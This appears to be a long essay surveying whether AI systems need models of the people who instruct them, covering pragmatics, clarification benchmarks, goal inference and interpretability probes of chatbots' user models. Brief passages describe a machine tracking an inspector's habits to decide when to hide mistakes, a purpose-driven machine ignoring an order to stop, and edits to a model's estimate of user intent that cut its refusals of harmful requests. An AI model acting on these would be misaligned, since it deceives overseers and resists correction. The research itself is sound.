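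### The Humpty Dumpty objection

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty uses "glory" to mean "a nice knock-down argument" and insists that a word means whatever he chooses. If speakers could do this, it would be unreasonable to expect any listener, human or machine, to understand what they meant.

Alfred MacKay accused his fellow philosopher Keith Donnellan of holding Humpty Dumpty's theory. Donnellan answered that you can't intend to achieve something by a method you don't expect to work, so a speaker can't mean something that she doesn't expect her audience to grasp. He added that if he ended his reply with "There's glory for you", his readers would understand, because they had just been reading about Humpty Dumpty. Davidson liked this answer. Humpty Dumpty fails Donnellan's test because he admits that Alice can't know what he means until he tells her.

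The same test limits what the woman can mean by "the shed". She can use it to mean the garage when she talks to her husband, who has heard her do so for years. She has no good reason to expect a machine delivered that morning to understand, though she may not think about this. If the makers tell her that the machine takes everyone's words in their ordinary sense, and she takes this in, she can no longer mean the garage by "shed" when she talks to the machine. If she then says it from habit, she has made a slip. The machine will still empty the wrong building, though probably less often.

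### Mistaken speakers

Donnellan also discussed speakers who are wrong about the facts, such as Jones, who says "Smith's murderer is insane" about a man he wrongly believes killed Smith. Davidson thought the words still refer to the real murderer, though Jones is talking about the man he has in mind. To know who that is, a listener has to know whom Jones suspects.

Household mistakes are often easier to catch, although getting machines to look is difficult. A machine that looks inside the blue box will find the photographs, and it can stop and check with the speaker without first working out what she believed.

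*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as a guess that a bug was in a particular file, to tasks from six existing benchmarks. The tasks and their correct solutions stayed the same, so an agent could often find the mistake by investigating. Five models did worse with the suggestion in 29 of the 30 comparisons. In the worst case, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on command-line tasks fell from 67 to 36 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell only from 68 to 62 per cent. Telling the models to watch for misleading suggestions helped only partly.

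General knowledge can also reveal a mistaken belief. *XYBench* (Wiggers, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to thicken frosting that won't stay on their cupcakes, when the actual cause is that the cupcakes haven't cooled. Anyone who bakes might suspect this, whoever was asking.

### Build What I Mean

Habitual omissions can be harder to catch, because the situation may not show what the speaker left out. *When Contextual Inference Fails* introduced a benchmark for such omissions in March 2026, called *Build What I Mean*, in which two imaginary speakers tell a builder where to put coloured blocks on a grid. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, 12 of which omit either the colour or the number of blocks. For example, the speaker might ask for a stack of three red blocks and then for "a yellow stack" beside it. Most people would make the yellow stack three blocks high too.

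This kind of inference is always right with a speaker called Pragmatic Pia, but with Literal Lisa it is right for only four of the 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the builder learns what the speaker wanted, so it can discover how the two speakers differ.

In one experiment, three models that were current in late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. For complete instructions, their average ratings were above 3.85 with both speakers. For incomplete ones, GPT's average was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's was about 0.3 lower and Claude's 0.1 lower. People who did the same task showed a larger difference than any of the models. When the researchers asked the models to compare the speakers, the models' answers correctly identified Pia as easier to follow but wrongly stated that Lisa left out more,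 when both left out the same amount.

In the other experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction. They earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. Let p be the probability that the usual inference is right.

- Inferring earns 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, which is 20p − 10.
- Asking earns 10 − 5, or 5, if the answer is correct.
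- Inferring is therefore better only if 20p − 10 is more than 5, so p must be above 0.75.

The table shows what a builder would earn on the 24 incomplete instructions. It assumes that the builder knows from the start which speaker is which, that answers are always correct, that the inference is right on exactly four of Lisa's 12 trials, and that the builder never misplaces a block.

| Strategy | Pia | Lisa | Total |
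|---|---|---|---|
| Always infer | 120 | −40 | 80 |
| Always ask | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Infer with Pia, ask Lisa | 120 | 60 | 180 |

A builder that ignores who is speaking can expect at most 120 points, a third less than it could have earned. The loss would be much smaller if speakers like Lisa were rare. If only one incomplete instruction in ten came from her, a builder that always inferred would average 8.7 points per instruction, against 9.5 for one that treated the speakers differently.

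None of the models adapted its questions much to the speaker. The next table shows the points for all 40 instructions, calculated from the reported accuracies and numbers of questions.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

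The 16 complete instructions are worth 160 points, so the best strategy would earn 340 and always inferring would earn 240. All three models scored less than 240. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT but earned fewer points, because it lost points for asking nearly 24 questions. It also got about one structure in seven wrong despite asking about almost everything that was missing, so not all of its errors came from failing to understand the speaker. Each model played only four sessions, so the differences between them could partly be chance.

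The most striking case is GPT, which was less confident with Lisa but never asked her a question. By contrast, half of the human participants typed at least one question, even though nobody replied. Those 40 people queried 37 per cent of Lisa's instructions and 28 per cent of Pia's.

### Asking instead of modelling

A machine can ask a clarifying question to get information about one instruction without modelling the person who gave it. In the block game, asking Lisa turns a loss of 40 points into a gain of 60. But the answers in the game were always correct, which is often not true of answers in real conversations.

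*From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) describes sessions in which 19 people held facts that a planning agent needed. After the agent produced a wrong plan, 43 per cent of people's replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 per cent of a simulated user's replies. Suppose 43 per cent of answers in the block game also omitted the needed fact, and the builder then had to infer it. Inferring without asking would be better whenever the inference was right more than about 56 per cent of the time, instead of 75 per cent. Asking would still be better with Lisa, but the builder would lose about 9 points over her 12 incomplete instructions instead of gaining 60.

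*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of incomplete instructions for software tasks, warns that extra questions can also waste the user's effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant information. A machine can't decide what to ask just by looking for ambiguous words. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people building with blocks mostly asked about what the task required, such as which way a row should face, and that their questions had little to do with whether the wording was ambiguous.

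The bigger problem is noticing that a question is needed. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed several essential details from each or made them unclear. Models solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide when to ask for it. Many of the gaps became visible only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61 per cent of the missing or unclear details when it could explore the database, and 11 per cent when it had only the task description. Similarly, a machine may not know to ask about the photographs until it has opened the box.

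An agent can't get far without a goal, but it can easily finish a job while breaking a rule it doesn't know about. In *AM-Bench* (2026), leaving out the goal or making it vague cut the share of tasks that agents completed by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. Leaving out a constraint or making it vague cut completion by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraint fell by 73 points.

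Even a model that recognises a gap in a request may not ask about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models on 1,000 questions. Most models could pick out most of the ambiguous questions when told to look for them, though they also labelled many clear ones as ambiguous. When told simply to answer, they asked for clarification on at most about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found that agents writing long research reports usually showed no sign of noticing that a request was incomplete. When they did notice, they tended to state an assumption and carry on. Their reports were less useful to the person who had asked, though no less faithful to their sources.

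This does seem to be improving. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard gave the best models scores of 77 to 80 in December 2026, against 38 for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the original paper. The leaderboard's score for that model is higher than the paper's, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Training can also help. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 86 per cent of vague instructions, and correctly judged whether a question was needed in 84 per cent of cases, vague or clear.

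Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in ordinary use, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic adds that some of these questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

Most of these tests involve instructions with something missing, contradictory or unclear. The order to empty "the shed" seems complete, so even a machine that was very good at noticing gaps would probably not ask about it. It could instead read every order back before acting, perhaps as "I'm going to empty the wooden shed by the hedge." The woman could then correct any misreading of her private words, as well as her own slips, and the machine would need no information about her. But she would have to check every order, and she might stop paying attention if the machine was almost always right.

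### Keeping score

A machine could ask less often if it recorded how often its inferences about each person had been right. For each speaker, it needs to store only the number of inferences it has checked, n, and the number that were right, r. A standard estimate of the chance that the next inference will be right is (r + 1)/(n + 2), which starts at one half and moves towards the observed rate as n grows.

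Suppose a builder in the block game follows this rule and infers only when the estimate is above 0.75. At first it asks both speakers, and it learns from each answer whether its inference would have been right. After three successes with Pia, the estimate is 4/5, so the builder infers from then on and earns 3 × 5 + 9 × 10, or 105 points. With Lisa, it almost always keeps asking and earns about 60. The total is about 165, close to the 180 that a builder could earn if it knew the speakers from the start.

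People also learn about a speaker from results alone. In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues had 96 people play a game in which one partner chose words helpfully and the other picked any true word at random. Nobody told the players which was which. The players' confidence in ambiguous messages rose over time with the helpful partner and fell with the other, although they mostly kept choosing the same objects.

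By the usual definition of theory of mind, such a record isn't a model of Lisa's mind, because it contains nothing about what she believes or wants. The builder could keep the same two numbers about a faulty printer that sometimes left out a line. However, Alexandra Mayn's dissertation describes people who adapt in this way as building "a model of the speaker's pragmatic competence". The record is also an individual speaker model, though about as small as one can be, because it describes one person's habits and the machine uses it to interpret what she says.

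People's models of speakers usually contain more than a record of past success. Mayn and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants interpreted prices and times more precisely when they came from a "nerdy" character. The participants were using an idea of what such people are like. A record of past success is empty when a new person speaks, and it doesn't explain why an inference failed. If "the shed" has caused trouble before, the record can prompt the machine to ask what the speaker means, but the machine needs an answer, or a note of an earlier one, to learn that the speaker means the garage.

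The block game also made it easy to keep score because it revealed the right answer every time. At home, a person may tolerate or miss a mistake, and the machine would then count a failure as a success. Designers could make the record more useful by keeping separate counts for colours, quantities, places and so on, but enough of these counts would add up to a detailed description of the person.

Two numbers per speaker should satisfy Yudkowsky's limit on detail. Kumar and Garrabrant define a human model more broadly, and their definition would include these numbers because the machine learns them from what people say they want. There is some reason for this caution. A machine could keep the same two numbers on how often a particular inspector accepted reports that left out a mistake. It would have no more insight into the inspector's mind, but it could use the numbers to decide when to hide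 something.

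## Can a task's purpose be inferred without modelling whoever set it?

Someone who finds a corkscrew can tell what it is for without knowing who bought it. The spiral grips a cork, the handle gives enough force to pull it out, and few other jobs need that shape. A machine might similarly work out what an order is for from the task and its surroundings, and use that purpose to fill in what the words leave out. In the shed example, it could take the shelves down for Friday's painters without considering what the woman who gave the order believes or wants. CLIPS also infers goals, but by modelling how one person plans and speaks.

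### Goals without minds

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra think that infants understand actions in this way before they can explain actions by beliefs and desires. On their account, an infant relates an action to a goal state, which is how things will be afterwards, and to the physical constraints of the situation. The infant treats the action as aimed at the goal only if it is the most efficient way available to reach it. Gergely and Csibra call this the teleological stance, from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

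Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, compare two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by a future state of the world, while "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by something in the chicken's mind. The first answer is enough to predict that the chicken will walk round a parked car.

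The best-known evidence is an experiment with 12-month-olds from 1995, which Gergely describes in *What should a robot learn from an infant?*

1. The infants repeatedly watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle.
2. The rectangle then disappeared. In one new animation the small circle made the same jump over empty space, and in another it went straight to the large circle.
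3. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen that movement many times. The straight path was new to them, but it did not revive their interest.

Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so they seem to have expected the circle to take the direct route once it could. Other infants first saw the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing, so the jump had no point. They later looked equally long at both new animations, so the result can't come from a general interest in jumping. Even younger infants seem to care about efficiency. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review, describes a study in which six- to eight-month-olds looked longer at someone needlessly moving objects out of the way than at an arm bending around an obstacle in a way no real arm could.

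Researchers disagree about how to interpret this. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), the original report, presented the ability as a requirement for treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires. Gergely and Csibra later argued that infants don't need to attribute beliefs and desires to the agent. A simpler explanation is that infants expect everything to take the shortest path. In *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely reply that a path can only be the shortest one to a particular place, so the infant still has to represent a goal. Infants also don't always favour the shorter path, for example when it means squeezing through a narrow gap.

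The possibility that the infants credit the circle with a desire is harder to rule out. Csibra and Gergely admitted in 1998 that they had no way of showing otherwise. They suggested testing autistic children, who should pass if the stance is independent of theory of mind. That test would settle less than they hoped, since autistic people do have a theory of mind. Csibra and Gergely have since accepted evidence that seven-month-olds can attribute beliefs, so they can't argue that one-year-olds are too young to do so.

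The dispute matters less for a machine than for a theory of infancy. Whatever infants do, the calculation requires only the present state of the world, a possible future state and the effort of getting from one to the other, so a behaviourist genie could do it with a map.

However, Csibra and Gergely point out that the method fails when someone acts on a false belief. If the woman tells the machine to throw out the blue box because she is wrong about what is in it, a machine that considered only the real contents would infer that her goal was to get rid of the photographs.

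An order also gives the machine less evidence than the animation gave the infants. The infants could see where the circle stopped, but the machine needs to know what will happen after the shed is emptied, and nobody has emptied it yet. In *'Obsessed with goals'*, Csibra and Gergely describe inferring a goal from an action as an inverse problem, which can't be solved without further assumptions. Emptying a shed is an efficient step towards painting it, selling it, pulling it down or finding a lost ring.

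### What such things have been for

Past use could supply some of the missing assumptions. A screwdriver opens tins of paint well, but on Millikan's account that isn't its function, because it isn't why people keep making screwdrivers. Past use can therefore rule out purposes that efficiency alone would allow. A machine with records of thousands of household jobs could find that people who clear a room shortly before painters arrive nearly always do it to free the walls, and it could take the shelves down on that basis.

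The records would be little help with an unusual order. If the woman wants the shed empty because her son will record drums in it, few earlier cases resemble hers. It is also debatable whether function is ever fully separate from minds. Csibra and Gergely say that a tool's function is the goal people can efficiently achieve with it. They also report the psychologist Deborah Kelemen's view that children learn to see man-made objects as being for something because they understand the makers' intentions. Her evidence came from preschool children, who are old enough to know about intentions, so it can't show whether children understand function or intentions first.

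Lawyers have a different way of finding a purpose without asking the author. In the mid-twentieth century, Henry Hart and Albert Sacks taught American law students to assume that a legislature consists of "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable aims reasonably" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Legal Process*). A judge can then ask what such people could have been trying to achieve with a statute, without finding out the motives of several hundred politicians who may have voted for it for different reasons.

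Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, distinguishes the purpose an author actually had from an objective purpose, which a reasonable author would have had. He gives the actual purpose the most weight in wills, which have no second party to protect. An order about a shed has no second party either. A machine could still use the objective purpose, but it would need a model of what reasonable people aim at.

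### Vehicles in the park

If a machine infers a task's purpose, that purpose may conflict with the words of the instruction. In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about such conflicts using an imaginary ban on vehicles in a park. Hart thought that the words settle the clear cases, since an ordinary car is a vehicle whatever the rule is for. Fuller asked about a working army truck that some citizens want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it does no harm if the rule exists to keep visitors safe. Fuller concluded that even the clear cases depend on purpose.

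A later series of experiments, mostly with Brazilian volunteers, tested how people apply such rules. In one experiment, 200 people judged cases under four rules, including the vehicle ban and a ban on shoes in a house whose owner wanted clean floors.

- Some cases broke the wording but not the purpose, such as trying on brand-new shoes indoors. The estimated probability that a participant would call this a violation was 62 per cent.
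- Others defeated the purpose but kept to the wording, such as walking in with muddy bare feet. Here it was 22 per cent.

In another experiment, a restaurant had banned dogs because one had annoyed the customers. Ninety-seven per cent of participants thought a badly behaved dog broke the rule, 48 per cent thought a guide dog did, and 7 per cent thought a goldfish did.

The preference for wording depended on whether the researchers also asked about blame. In the last experiment, 364 people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule. Those who also rated how blameworthy the person was gave an average of 4.58 when only the wording was broken and 3.45 when only the purpose was defeated. Without the blame question, the averages were almost the same, at 3.46 and 3.54, possibly because people used the rule-breaking rating to express disapproval. *Comparative judgement for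 experimental philosophy*, a later study in which people compared pairs of possible vehicles, also found that both the wording and the intention behind the rule affected their judgements.

Most of these experiments show how people use a purpose they have been told, not how they work one out. The rules were also prohibitions, and people may treat an order to do something differently. Still, the results are a reason not to let purpose replace the words. If the machine leaves a heavy workbench in the shed because the painters can work round it, many people would probably say it hadn't emptied the shed.

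### What a room shows

A machine can also look for purposes in what people have already done to a place. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the observation that the people who live in a home have usually arranged it to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. She has been walking about the room and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

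Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice has two equally short routes across the room, one of which would break the vase. She takes the safe route 98 per cent of the time if she cares about the vase, and half the time if she doesn't. The robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that she cares. After one crossing that leaves the vase intact, that probability is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.50), or about 66 per cent. After ten independent crossings that all leave it intact, the probability is 0.98¹⁰ / (0.98¹⁰ + 0.50¹⁰), or about 99.9 per cent. But if the vase is in a corner she never passes, it would be intact whether or not she cares, so the probability stays at 50 per cent.

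Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), applies this reasoning to many possible preferences at once.

1. Features. A programmer lists the features of a state s that might matter, such as the number of broken vases. Alice's reward is θ · f(s), where f(s) is the list of features and θ is a list of unknown weights.
2. Behaviour. The algorithm assumes that Alice is roughly rational. She chooses an action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the total reward she can expect after taking it. She nearly always avoids costly mistakes but is careless about small ones.
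3. The past. For any set of weights, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the state the robot sees, s₀. This gives p(s₀ | θ).
4. Inference. It looks for weights that make s₀ likely, with a preference for small ones.
5. Action. The robot maximises θ_Alice + λθ_task, where θ_task comes from the order and λ sets how much the order counts.

Shah and colleagues compared this with a robot that considered only the order it was given and with two that had no model of Alice. One of these two was penalized for changing any feature of the room, and the other for making states of the world harder to reach.

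| Test | Order only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to the door | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Pick apples, with no order to do so | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Put a battery in the train, with an order that doesn't mention it | fails | fails | fails | passes |
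| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | fails | passes | passes | fails |

So the robot could avoid damage without a model of Alice, and in the last test it did better without one. It needed the model to tell which changes she would welcome, such as using up a battery to keep the train running. The tests used tiny grid worlds, and RLSP needed a programmer to supply the features and an exact description of how the world worked. It also needed a reasonable guess at how long Alice had been there. If it assumed she had taken 100 steps and picked only two apples, it inferred that she didn't much want apples.

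Later work relaxed some of these requirements. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) fits the idea into a general theory that treats the state of a room as a choice people have made implicitly. If a carpet shows no footprints, people have presumably been walking round it, and a robot should too. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and trained a network to simulate backwards from the present. Given one snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the system learned to balance too, though it sometimes fell over. But for running backwards, a much simpler method that rewarded any resemblance to the snapshot scored 12,443 on average, against 5,730 for the full system.

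This approach still models a person, because its result, θ_Alice, is an estimate of what one individual wants. Lindner and colleagues note that a real home reflects several people who get in each other's way. They also give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so its state doesn't show how clean he would like it. An order makes this problem worse, since someone who orders the shed emptied has shown that she doesn't want it as it is. The robot has to work out which parts of the current arrangement she still cares about. If the photographs are in a sealed plastic box on the top shelf and the paint tins are on the damp floor, someone has taken trouble over the photographs. A machine could perhaps infer this from the box alone, because sealed boxes are for keeping things dry.

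### Purposes that are about people

Some tasks depend on facts about people even if the machine ignores whoever set them. Kumar and Garrabrant think it would be difficult even to specify their city transit system without modelling the humans who will use it. A machine can measure journey times without such a model, but a design that saves four minutes by making everyone climb two flights of stairs to change trains is worse for someone with a pushchair, and people may avoid an empty underpass at midnight that they would happily use at noon.

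This purpose concerns the passengers, while the speaker is the official who ordered the design. A machine could therefore model passengers in detail without any information about the official. That would satisfy a ban on modelling the speaker but not Kumar and Garrabrant, who would count even a model learned from records of which trains people take as a model of humans. The engineers who check the design are probably passengers too, so the model could also cover them. City planners could instead give the machine fixed limits, such as a maximum walk to the nearest stop. They would then have to work out what passengers need themselves, and the machine could not detect an omission, such as a failure to allow for pushchairs.

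### How far up to go

A task also has more than one purpose. Suppose the woman wants the shed empty so that painters can do the walls, the walls painted so that the house will sell, and the house sold so that she can live nearer her daughter.

| Purpose | What would serve it |
|---|---|
| An empty shed | Carrying everything out |
| Painted walls | Taking the shelves down and putting a sheet over the workbench |
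| A quick sale | Throwing away anything that looks like junk, or leaving the shed and mending the roof |
| Living near her daughter | Looking for a flat to rent |

All four are real purposes of the same instruction, and each is a reason for the one above it. The further the machine follows this chain of reasons, the less its actions have to do with sheds. It can't use efficiency to decide where to stop, because emptying the shed may be a sensible step towards all four. Shah and colleagues saw a version of this danger in their results, since a robot that can infer that Alice likes apples may pick apples when she has asked for something else.

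A capable machine that gives priority to a task's purpose can also override the person who set it. Suppose the woman tells it to stop halfway through. If its goal is to get the walls painted, her order is an obstacle and it has a reason to carry on, even though she may have cancelled the painters or seen a wasps' nest.

Designers could reduce this risk by having the machine use the purpose only to choose among actions that the wording allows, and by making any later order to stop final. The machine would then take down the shelves, since the wording leaves open whether they count as contents. It would also carry out the workbench, which the painters don't need moved, and somebody would have to carry it back, but that seems a minor inconvenience. The choice of purpose could still cause harm, because the wording also allows the machine to throw the photographs away, and it might do so if the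 purpose were a quick sale.

The machine could choose a level by taking the most immediate purpose that explains the details of the order. The painters' booking explains why the woman said "Friday", and the sale of the house adds nothing further. The rule is sensible, but it assumes that somebody had a reason for saying "Friday", which is already a simple model of a speaker.

The rule can also give two answers. Suppose the calendar shows the painters coming on Friday morning and a charity van collecting unwanted furniture that afternoon. Either would explain the order. If it was for the painters, the workbench should go back in the shed afterwards, but if it was for the van, the woman wants to get rid of it. The machine can put the workbench on the lawn in either case, but it will have to ask her before the van arrives.

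## Do language models already model the people who instruct them?

CLIPS's designers chose what it would represent about the person it was helping, so they knew what those representations were. A large language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of text, and its developers have to find out afterwards what it has learned. People now routinely give such systems instructions in ordinary language, so it matters whether the systems already contain models of the people who instruct them.

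### Predicting text and modelling its authors

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that training a network to predict text encourages it to work out what sort of person is writing, because people's beliefs and goals affect what they write next. For example, an older version of GPT-3 was given a passage about a bowling ball and a leaf falling in a vacuum. It continued that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate when the passage described Pat as a physicist, but expected the ball to land first when Pat had never seen the demonstration.

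Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three kinds of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article contains ten statements by one author, and nothing in it identifies the author's type.

Suppose the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, and an article opens with five statements from set A. A B-type author can't have written it. An O-type author would open with five statements from set A in only one article out of 32 on average, so the author is A-type with probability 1 / (1 + 1/32), or about 97 per cent. The next statement comes from set A with probability 98.5 per cent. A predictor that ignored authors and used only the overall frequencies would give this a probability of 50 per cent.

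Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89 per cent of the time.

But the network might only be counting the statements from each set, and in this encyclopedia that count contains all the information the text provides about the author. On the same assumptions, a perfect reader of the first five statements would also be right 98 per cent of the time, failing only on the one O-type article in 16 that opens with five statements from a single set. The network therefore extracted about all the available information, but its accuracy doesn't show whether it represented an author or a tally, or whether the two differ in such a simple world.

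Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, suspect that surface patterns explain much of what looks like theory of mind in larger models too. They gave GPT-4o-mini 200 simulated scenes. In one, somebody asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If the speaker doesn't know about the handle, she is making a request, and the listener should tell her that the window won't open. If both people know, and each knows that the other knows, she is asking whether the window can still be opened. The model often chose actions that didn't fit what the characters believed.

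That was a small model, tested in November 2024. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) found that GPT-5.4 averaged 73 per cent on five theory-of-mind tests when they asked it the questions directly, and about 96 per cent inside a program that tracked what each character had seen and therefore believed. The higher score is partly due to the program, but the lower one clearly understates what the model can contribute. Both studies are about characters in stories, and a model could do well on those without representing the person instructing it.

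### Reading the user from inside a chatbot

Researchers can also look inside a model by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a version of the chatbot Llama 2. They used thousands of conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 played users of each kind. The probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate when applied after a prompt asking about the user, and 91 to 96 per cent accurate when applied at the end of the user's own message.

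If someone types "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe classifies the user as wealthy. In a talk, Fernanda Viégas (2024), one of the researchers, asked whether the probe was capturing the attributes of users or "merely the attributes of their words".

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well classifiers could do from the words alone. He trained them on the same conversations using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, without a language model.

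| Attribute | Probe, after a prompt about the user | Probe, end of the user's message | Wording alone | Wording alone, trained on GPT-3.5's users and tested on Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% | 76% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% | 90% |

Every score in the first column is within the margin of error of the score for wording alone, and every score in the second is below the score for wording alone. The last column shows that some of the clues were habits of the model playing the user, not signs of age or gender. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can't establish that the chatbot has a model of its user. It can't rule one out either, because the conversations were written to reveal the attributes, which left the probes only two to eight points to improve on the score for wording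 alone.

Garg's comparison also doesn't test whether the chatbot uses the information. Chen and colleagues used their second kind of probe to steer the chatbot, and that evidence doesn't depend on beating a word count. But information that researchers can read from a network may not affect its behaviour. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a probe could reliably read a signal in Google's Gemma model, but pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found didn't reliably change the model's choices about risk.

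### What a model assumes and what it does

A model's guess about its user would affect how it carries out an order, even if the guess is wrong. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore compared their readings with what they call a revealed belief. For example, if someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model recommends an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan.

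The researchers, who worked with the AI research organisation Transluce, trained a second language model to answer questions about the first one's activations, such as which country the first model assumes the user is from. They trained it on invented examples, then tested it on real conversations with people who had completed a survey. With the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models, the second model identified the user's gender correctly 61 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for asking Llama directly. It matched Llama's revealed belief about the user's gender 73 per cent of the time, so it was better at detecting Llama's assumption than the user's actual gender.

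These are modest figures for a question with two common answers, and the researchers didn't compare them with a classifier that saw only the words. Revealed beliefs are also hard to measure. When asked to write a story about the user, Llama almost always made the main character female, whoever the user was. The experiments that changed the activations are stronger evidence. The researchers found 14 neurons linked to France, and the more strongly they activated these neurons, the more likely Llama was to give France as the user's country, even though the user's message hadn't changed.

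Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to isolate everything a language model assumes about its user in one short list of numbers. They used three models with seven or eight billion parameters each and about 58,000 conversations and prompts, many from real users.

1. They show one copy of the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as income, political views and whether the user means harm. They record the probability it gives each answer.
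2. They take the copy's activations at the end of the conversation, h, and compress them into 128 numbers, v = Ah.
3. A second copy gets the questions but not the conversation. They add Bv to its activations.
4. They adjust A and B until the second copy's answers are as close as possible to the first's.

The second copy can get information about the user only through v. To test whether v affects the answers, Holmov and colleagues edited it, for example by adding the difference between the average "male" and "female" lists. In Llama 3.1 this changed 78 per cent of the answers about the chosen attribute. Applying the same method to the raw activations changed 21 per cent, and random changes of the same size altered 13 per cent. The edits weren't very precise, since they also changed 37 per cent of the answers about the other 12 attributes.

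Llama refused 98 per cent of a set of harmful requests, but only 62 per cent after Holmov and colleagues shifted its estimate of the user's intent from adversarial to benign. Shifting its estimate of the user's gender had little more effect than a random change. They conclude that whether a model refuses depends partly on its estimate of the user.

Alternatively, the edited direction may represent a suspicious request more than a suspicious person, since many of the examples of bad intent came from a collection of prompts designed to get round safety training. Four attributes, including the user's intent and trust in AI, lay along almost the same direction, as they would if the network had a single measure of how dangerous a conversation looked. The study also compared its readings with random numbers and not with wording, so it leaves Garg's question open.

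### Two tests of speaker-blindness

The question of whether a machine models the speaker could be about what the machine does or what information it contains, and each needs its own test.

The behavioural test is to change the speaker and keep the words and setting fixed. A machine passes if its actions are equally likely whoever is speaking:

P(action | words, setting, speaker 1) = P(action | words, setting, speaker 2)

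In *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. Claude Code gives the model the email address of the user's account. The researchers presented 280 identities by changing that address and a short note about the person's work. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 chose what to do in a dilemma and then rated its confidence that it would actually do so. Its confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower on average with well-known AI researchers and executives than with ordinary Americans. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, it was 5 points lower. In a separate comparison of 24 models from several companies, 22 reported lower confidence with her than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

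So current models fail the strict version of the test, though usually by a small amount. The tasks didn't involve ambiguous orders, and a model's sensitivity to the speaker can vary between kinds of task. In the block-building game, for instance, GPT-5.1 asked either speaker almost no questions, although it was less confident with Literal Lisa. Reading a model's written reasoning can't replace the test, since Claude mentioned recognising the user in its reasoning in fewer than one in 100 trials.

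The representational test asks whether the machine's internal state reveals facts about the speaker beyond what the wording gives away. Researchers can train one classifier on the words and another on the words and activations together, then compare them:

gain = accuracy(words and activations) − accuracy(words alone)

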